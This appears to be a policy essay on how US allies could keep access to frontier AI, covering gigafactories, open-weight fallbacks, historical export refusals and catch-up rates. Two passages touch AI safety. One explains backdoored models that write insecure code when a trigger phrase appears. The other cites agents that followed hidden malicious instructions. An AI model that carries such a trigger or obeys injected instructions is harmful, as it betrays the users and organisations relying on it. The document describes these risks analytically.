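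The EU got little in return. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, notes that the deal neither funds the $40 billion of purchases nor guarantees that the chips will arrive. President Trump was threatening new export restrictions on AI chips around the same time. The Commission later signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, which the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform says will give the gigafactories "seamless access" to hardware. The three companies surely want to sell, but Control Data's willingness to sell did not help France in the 1960s.

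Britain has relied more on agreements than the EU has. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025, uses 5,448 Nvidia processors, about a fifth as many as Europe's best AI factory. Unlike any gigafactory, it is already paid for and running. Britain has had no domestically owned company at the frontier since Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. The government instead signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, covering the use of their models in public services and cooperation on security.

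The memorandum with Anthropic did not protect Britain from the American order of June 2026. The British and American governments had signed a broader technology agreement in September 2025, but the United States suspended it that December because of other trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital services. An ally that bargains for access may therefore have to keep making concessions unrelated to AI to retain it.

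South Korea's government and companies both plan to buy large numbers of American AI chips. In 2025 the government set aside 1.46 trillion won, about a billion dollars, to buy some 13,000 Nvidia processors. That October, Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000, about 50,000 for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. Europe hopes its gigafactories will attract similar private demand, but has less evidence that they will. Korea also has bargaining power because Nvidia's chips need fast memory, most of which comes from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung.

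The Korean government is also running a contest to produce a national model, with a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to reduce them to two. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team, partly because its model relied on a component from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The judges did not object to any team's use of processors from the American company Nvidia, because Korean teams can write their own software but cannot yet replace those chips.

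In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, which ordered the cut-off in June, did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. These promises might help an ally learn of a danger sooner, but they do little for access because neither obliges a company to keep supplying a model.

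### The choice posed by open-weight models

An ally can go on using Claude or GPT and keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve in case of an American refusal.

Scores from Artificial Analysis give a rough idea of how much quality a country would lose without American models. On the revised index, the best model with published weights was 26 points behind the best closed model, so a country that switched to it would give up that much. The best open models are Chinese. If the country ruled those out and used Large 4, it would lose at least another seven points. The index doesn't measure how much these points matter in practice. A tax office that summarises letters might hardly notice the difference, but a security agency trying to find software flaws before its enemies do would probably notice it at once.

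The objection that Chinese models could send data to China is weaker when a company runs downloaded weights on its own computers. The company then sends nothing to China itself, and if it disconnects those computers from the internet, the model cannot send anything either.

Other objections to Chinese models are harder to answer. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Nobody can yet find such a trigger reliably by examining the billions of numbers that make up the model. Chinese models also tend to repeat their government's position on subjects such as Taiwan, which matters more to a school than to a factory. Some have also been easy to manipulate. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on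 average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The department has an interest in discouraging foreigners from using Chinese AI, and the models it tested are now old, but a buyer could repeat the tests on newer ones.

The supply of open models may also end, because a developer that has published one model doesn't have to publish the next. The Chinese company Moonshot had not released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis revised its index. Le Fil IA notes that counting Kimi as open makes the gap between closed and open models look much smaller, between 3 and 12 points. If other Chinese developers also start withholding their best models, an ally's reserve model will fall further behind every few months. An ally that relied on Chinese releases would then have exchanged the risk of an American refusal for the risk of a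 Chinese one, although the Chinese refusal would be slower and less disruptive.

Large 4 avoids most of these difficulties for a European buyer, and its weights have been available since 29 October. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) describes it as close to the big Chinese models but no rival to Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and identifies its running cost as its main weakness. The model uses only 49 billion of its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters for each piece of text it processes, but all of them must be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up 1,050 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 14 chips, or in practice two servers with eight each.

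### Whether a fallback is worth the money

Critics of national AI programmes have a good case on cost. A gigafactory will need at least €4 billion, and its operator will have to replace the processors within a few years. Governments also like to spread the benefits. The EU plans up to seven gigafactories, and companies may divide a single one among several countries. Splitting one up suits a service that answers many small requests, but it makes training harder because data takes longer to travel between distant processors.

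Lack of demand may be the bigger problem. EPRS reports that the EU lacks computing capacity, while Open Future doubts that Europeans will need so much of the kind gigafactories provide. Both can be right, because companies all over Europe need ordinary cloud services but very few train large models. At their minimum size, the seven gigafactories would have about 600,000 processors in total, and Mistral trained the best European model on fewer than 4,000. Supporters can fairly reply that Mristral might have built a better model with more chips, but one company will not fill seven gigafactories. This is presumably why the tender lets American cloud companies rent space.

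The best reply to the critics is that a fallback can be useful even if nobody ever needs it. Suppose access to the best American models is worth €10 billion a year to a country. With no alternative, the country might accept any American demand that costs it less than €10 billion to keep that access. With a fallback worth €6 billion a year, it should refuse any demand that costs more than €4 billion. If there were only a 5 percent chance each year that Washington would deny access for a year, the fallback would be worth €300 million a year as insurance. Its effect on negotiations could be worth much more, provided Washington makes such demands and believes the country would switch.

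This argument supports a much smaller programme than the EU's. A country that only wants a fallback needs downloaded weights, enough chips to run them, and staff who have practised moving essential services from one model to another. It doesn't have to train a frontier model. With 25,000 H100s, the number of processors in Europe's best AI factory, it could run about 1,500 copies of a model the size of Large 4, and each copy can serve many people at once. The chips would still be American, and Washington could refuse to replace them when they wore out, but they would keep working until then.

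The main reason to pay Mistral or a Korean team to train new models is the fear that Chinese companies will stop publishing theirs. Training Mistral's Large 4 took far less computing than a gigafactory would provide, so Europe could fund a developer of that size for years even if the gigafactories failed. The resulting models would be well behind the frontier, and paying for them makes sense only if governments are prepared to use them.

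## How far the historical cases predict the politics of AI access

Only two of the six main American refusals and restrictions since the 1960s were followed by a lasting substitute, and neither is a clear example of an ally building what it could not buy. India built the PARAM supercomputer but was not an ally, and Europe never lost the GPS signal before or after it built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In the table, "made little difference" means that the country kept much the same plans, policies and suppliers.

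| Case | Lasting capability | Compliance | Resentment | Made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: largest computers, 1960s to 1976 | No | Partly | Unclear | Mostly |
| Britain: computers for Serpukhov, 1970–71 | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
| Western Europe: pipeline equipment, 1982 | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| France: Cray computers, 1982–83 | No | Partly | Unclear | Partly |
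| India: Cray computers, 1980s to 1992 | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Europe: GPS, from the 1990s | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The "no" for French capability in the 1960s is open to dispute, because France founded a national computer company in 1966 and builds some of the world's largest computers today. But officials had begun planning that company before the refusal, the company never built a very large machine, and the weapons branch turned to Bull mainly because nuclear testing had ended. Anyone who thinks the old embargoes had more influence on the choice of Bull could change the "no" to "partly".

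Where compliance was partial, the country made a specific concession but kept its main policy. France promised to reserve its 6600 for civilian use but went on building nuclear weapons, Britain accepted conditions on two computers, and France renegotiated a telephone contract with the Soviet Union to get a Cray. Europe moved Galileo's signals because of an American letter about jamming, not because of the blurring of GPS.

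Most rows mark resentment as unclear because it counts only if it shows in later decisions. The pipeline ban made European governments furious, but there is little sign that it changed what they bought afterwards. India's weather forecasters went back to Cray in the 2000s.

### The argument that refusals backfire

The argument from history is that a refusal shows a country how much it depends on the United States, so the country invests in a substitute. On this account, the investment succeeds, and the substitute then reduces US influence or sales.

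The blurring of GPS supports the claim about dependence, since it reminded civilian users every day who controlled the signal. The refusal to let France have the 6600 supports it less well, because France had already seen General Electric take over Bull. Governments may notice their dependence without being refused anything. Weymouth (2025) describes them as turning towards digital sovereignty to contain technology companies' power over infrastructure, and the companies have that power whether or not anyone has cut a country off.

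India is the best example of a refusal that prompted investment. France was already discussing Plan Calcul when Washington refused it the 6600, and European ministers approved the money to develop Galileo after the United States had stopped blurring GPS signals. Serpukhov did not lead Britain to start a new computer programme, and the companies caught by the pipeline ban shipped their equipment anyway.

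Investment produced a working substitute in India, with foreign processors, and in Europe, after eighteen years. CII never built its answer to the 6600.

The evidence that substitutes weaken the United States is even weaker. Galileo gave Europe a signal that Washington cannot switch off, but American forces can still jam its open service in a war zone. Washington lost its say over what India calculated once India had the PARAM, while CII later merged with an American-controlled company. Japan, which Washington had refused nothing in these cases, did more to loosen American control over supercomputers than any of the refused countries did, because Fujitsu could offer a French customer quick delivery while Cray waited for a licence. A refusal may therefore hurt the United States most when a third country is ready to sell.

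The whole chain is doubtful even if each step is plausible. If each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four hold would be only 24 percent.

### What the cases leave out

Six cases are a small sample, and they are hardly independent because France took part in four of them. Each also had several causes, so we cannot know whether de Gaulle's ministers would still have approved Plan Calcul in 1966 if the 6600 had arrived on time.

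A more serious problem is that historians write about refusals that led to a quarrel, a national programme or a bomb. Exporters in the 1960s mostly applied only for licences they expected to get, and a laboratory that asked for a large computer, heard that a licence was unlikely and bought a smaller one would leave little in the archives. Just ten such cases would lower the share of refusals that preceded a lasting substitute from two in six to two in sixteen.

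Allies were fairly quiet in 2026 too. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June, within weeks of losing access to Anthropic's Fable. France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European governments as tired of waiting for Washington to decide who could use the most capable hacking models, but they argued about it only on the sidelines of the Ankara summit in July.

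### What seems to decide the outcome

Five conditions seem to explain most of the differences between the cases. With only six cases, almost any five conditions could be made to fit, so these five are better treated as guesses to test against AI than as findings.

A country is less likely to build its own technology if it can already get something nearly as good. French weapons designers had their IBM Stretch, and civilian GPS users could buy corrections. An ally that loses access to Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model, and several people have measured how far behind it would then be:

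| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo (United States), 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Barry | Hacking and cyber defence | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

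*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. It includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which implies that Moonshot has published the weights it was holding back in October. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about as much, on average, as GPT-5 trails GPT-5.5.

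The longer lag on private tests, from *How far behind are open models?*, is probably the better guide to new work. But Washington was worried about hacking, so the most relevant lag for the refusals of 2026 is the one in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If that lag holds, an ally that lost access to Fable in June could expect to download a model with about the same hacking ability around the turn of the year.

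This second-best supply is good, but it comes mostly from China, and *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing is tightening its control over frontier models as well. A government that would rather not rely on Chinese models could use Amazon's Ergo and fall about twelve weeks further behind. Ergo is American, but Washington cannot recall weights that a foreign government has already copied.

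Whether a single state buyer is enough depends on what it is buying. The DAM alone could not sustain CII's large computer, while the public has paid for Galileo for two decades. In AI, a government could support a developer of Mistral's size almost indefinitely, but it could not pay for the whole industry. Epoch AI puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion, about a hundred times what the EU hopes to raise in public money for its gigafactories over several years. Epoch also estimates that the leading American developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing, which leaves plenty for others to rent. But it expects their share to grow, and much of the rest belongs to American cloud companies.

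Denials also differ in whether the supplier can cut off a customer it already serves. A Control Data 6600 computer kept working after delivery, and so does an AI chip, but a provider can end access to a hosted model within a day.

Hosted access will probably produce a lasting worry about a cut-off that may never come, as GPS did. Users notice the loss of a hosted model at once, which could provoke a stronger reaction than the computer embargoes did. But the government can also restore a model in a day, and a refusal that ends within three weeks gives nobody time to build an alternative.

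American companies have usually lobbied against refusals that cost them sales. IBM and Control Data both wanted to supply the French weapons designers, and the head of Cray wrote to the White House about his licences. Anthropic obeyed the order of June 2026 but publicly objected the same day. It argued that recalling a model over one narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every company. Its product was available again in less than three weeks, though the objection may not have been the reason.

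A dispute over testing in the autumn went differently. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which draws on British and American reports, the White House asked companies in late September to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials argued that American models should first be tested for safety in the United States. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the US government had reversed its position.

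The companies' silence is understandable, because they earn money from foreign customers but not from foreign inspectors. An ally can count on their help to keep buying a model, but probably not to inspect it before release. Britain regained its early access anyway, so a refusal can evidently end without company lobbying.

### How quickly an ally could catch up

The pace of technological change also mattered in the earlier cases. Galileo could take eighteen years to build and still be useful, because satellite navigation does much the same job as it did in 1998. A computer eighteen years behind in 1966 would have been obsolete, and AI is advancing faster than either technology.

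The most careful estimate of that speed is in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that a model's capability C depends on the computing F used to train it:

C = k ln F + b

From three generations of Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated k, the gain from more computing, at 0.168. Among leading models, b, the quality of the training methods, rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

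MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16 to 60 times, by following the models that used computing most efficiently. The difference matters a good deal to a small programme. The table shows how long it would have to wait to match an existing model with less computing than the original took.

| Computing available | Sixfold gain a year | 16-fold | 60-fold |
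|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| A hundredth of the original | 31 months | 20 months | 13 months |

These times depend on the programme learning new methods as soon as the leaders do, but the leading American companies keep many of theirs secret. Ho and colleagues also give a range of one to fifty for their estimate. At one, methods do not improve at all, and the smaller programme never catches up.

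Matching last year's model is also much easier than matching this year's. On the same scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A country that had every new method but never bought another chip would gain only about 0.3 a year, so it would fall another five and a half months behind each year. To keep pace, it would have to multiply its training compute by about 4.5 every year.

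Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 are more encouraging for allies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, but still called computing an important foundation for research.

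Allies already have computers of roughly the necessary size. If processors run at 40 percent of their maximum speed, Britain's Isambard-AI could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a year and a half, and a gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips could do it in about twelve days. On similar assumptions, Mistral used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train Large 4, a fifth of Anthropic's figure.

With methods improving sixfold a year, a fivefold shortage of computing puts a developer about eleven months behind. Computing in the final training run therefore probably explains less than a year of Mistral's lag behind those Claude models. Any further lag must come from methods, data and the experiments that Anthropic ran beforehand. An ally that is refused access may be wrong to respond mainly by buying chips.

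The word "most" leaves open the possibility that Mythos and Fable, the models Washington withheld, used more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov points this out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure.

Small programmes may also gain less from new methods than large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique cuts the computing needed by about a tenth in a small run but by three quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. An ally limited to small runs could copy such a technique exactly and still get only part of the benefit.

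### If AI research speeds itself up

All these estimates assume that progress continues at roughly its past pace. If AI systems do more and more of the research, the leaders could widen their lead before any ally's programme is ready.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found some evidence of this. Lorica (2026) summarises its study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration. Depending on the method, the pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and only 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*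 (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

If the frontier moves twice as fast, an ally that stays four months behind has twice as large a gap in capability. Measuring the lag in months would miss this increase. It also leaves out models that companies use internally but have not released.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. The EU may not make its first payment to an AI gigafactory until the second half of 2028. If Mowshowitz is even roughly right, Europe will finish these data centres too late for the competition they were meant to help it enter.

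Losing access to the best models would also slow an ally's own research, and the old cases offer little guidance on this effect. The 6600 helped the French build bombs, but it would have helped them much less in building a better computer. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. In this model, a company whose AI lets its staff do four times as much would do research 2.1 times as fast, and a rival without that AI would get none of the gain. A rival with equally good staff and AI but a twentieth of the computing for experiments would work at about a quarter of the leader's speed.

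Tadepalli draws a different conclusion from the same equation. Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing for experiments as its researchers became more productive, and counting that computing separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is only slightly reassuring for an ally, which also has difficulty getting large amounts of computing for research.

There are better reasons to doubt that the leaders will soon pull far ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains far behind them in choosing what to work on. The lag of open-weight models has not obviously grown either. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, and Raschka put it at about three for the best Chinese model in December. The two used different methods, so this is only weak evidence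 that the followers are keeping up.

The pessimists are probably right that no ally's programme will reach the frontier, and that this would be true even if AI research were not accelerating. Their case against keeping a fallback model is weaker, because it can still do routine work as well as before when a better model exists.

### Arguments for and against giving allies access

Reiners makes the fullest case for guaranteed access. In Reiners's view, the June order was a hasty response to a reported flaw in Fable's safeguards, and Europeans exaggerated the danger of a deliberate cut-off. But their fear makes them less willing to join an American-led system that Washington wants as a counterweight to China. Reiners also argues that the United States would give up little by guaranteeing access, since it has easier ways to pressure allies than shutting down its own most profitable companies.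 Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made guaranteed access his main request on a visit to Washington but did not secure it.

Reiners also points out that the Trump administration has accepted this reasoning in another case. In 2025 it relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips for China because it feared that blocking their sale would only help the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. It would be odd to worry about driving an adversary to another supplier but not about driving an ally to one.

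Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, wants allies to depend on the United States without a guarantee of access. Decode39 describes his position as "trusted interdependence", in which allies specialise within an American-led system and give up trying to be self-sufficient. This would be cheaper for everyone than a dozen national programmes. But a French official might want a written guarantee, because Kissinger encouraged France to expect a computer in 1974 and approval took two more years.

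The case for restriction rests mostly on security. When the Trump administration declined in June to give the other G7 members access to Anthropic's best models, a supporter of the decision described it as "America making sure the technology is protected", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026). Each additional agency with access to a powerful hacking model is another place where a spy could steal a password or a careless employee could misuse the model. Someone who considers Germany and Japan friendly could still support restriction if they think some of those countries' networks are less secure than Anthropic's.

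Trump has also said that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot", in an interview quoted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Some officials value that lead for its own sake, which gives them a reason to refuse allies access even when there is no security risk. Allies are unlikely to find that reason persuasive.

The security argument for refusing allies access is strong for versions of a model with few safeguards and much weaker for ordinary commercial versions. Anthropic can check requests to Fable and block suspicious ones, but nobody can monitor what users do with downloaded weights. Refusing allies the commercial version may lead their users to switch to downloaded models.

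Restriction also only delays attackers. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking, defenders have about that long to repair their software before attackers can download a similar tool. American companies with the best model can use those months well, but a Polish power company without it has the same deadline and weaker tools, and an attack on Poland's grid would be bad for NATO too. This favours giving the strongest models to allied defenders early, under strict conditions, as Anthropic's Glasswing programme has done for some of them.

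Anthropic accepts part of the case for government control. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An ally could still lose access under such a process, but it would be able to see why.

### Five predictions

The predictions below depend on conditions that may not occur, and each is listed with a result that would count against it. The prediction about compliance is the least certain because it rests mainly on how France and Britain behaved over a handful of computers.

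1. If Washington again withholds a commercial model from allies for less than three months, their governments will spend more on existing plans but start no large new programme. This would be wrong if, within a year, an ally committed at least €1 billion to a programme it had not already planned, and its own papers gave the refusal as the main reason.

2. If a refusal lasts much longer while open-weight models stay within about six months of the frontier, allied governments will rely mostly on models they download from abroad. Two years into the refusal, a country whose public bodies did most of their AI work on a domestic model would be a clear counterexample.

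3. If open-weight models fall more than a year behind and Washington makes access conditional, most allies will accept specific American terms, such as stricter controls on chips for China, and keep their wider policies. Several large allies going without American models for a year in order to reject such terms would refute this.

4. If the United States stops selling AI chips to an ally, that ally will still have no comparable processor of its own ten years later. The sign of failure would be a frontier model trained on chips that the ally could design and manufacture without American permission.

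5. If AI research continues at twice its old pace until the end of 2028, Europe's gigafactories will mainly run models that others have trained. An allied developer that used one to reduce its distance from the best American model, measured in capability and not only in months, would show that the leaders' acceleration had not shut everyone else out.
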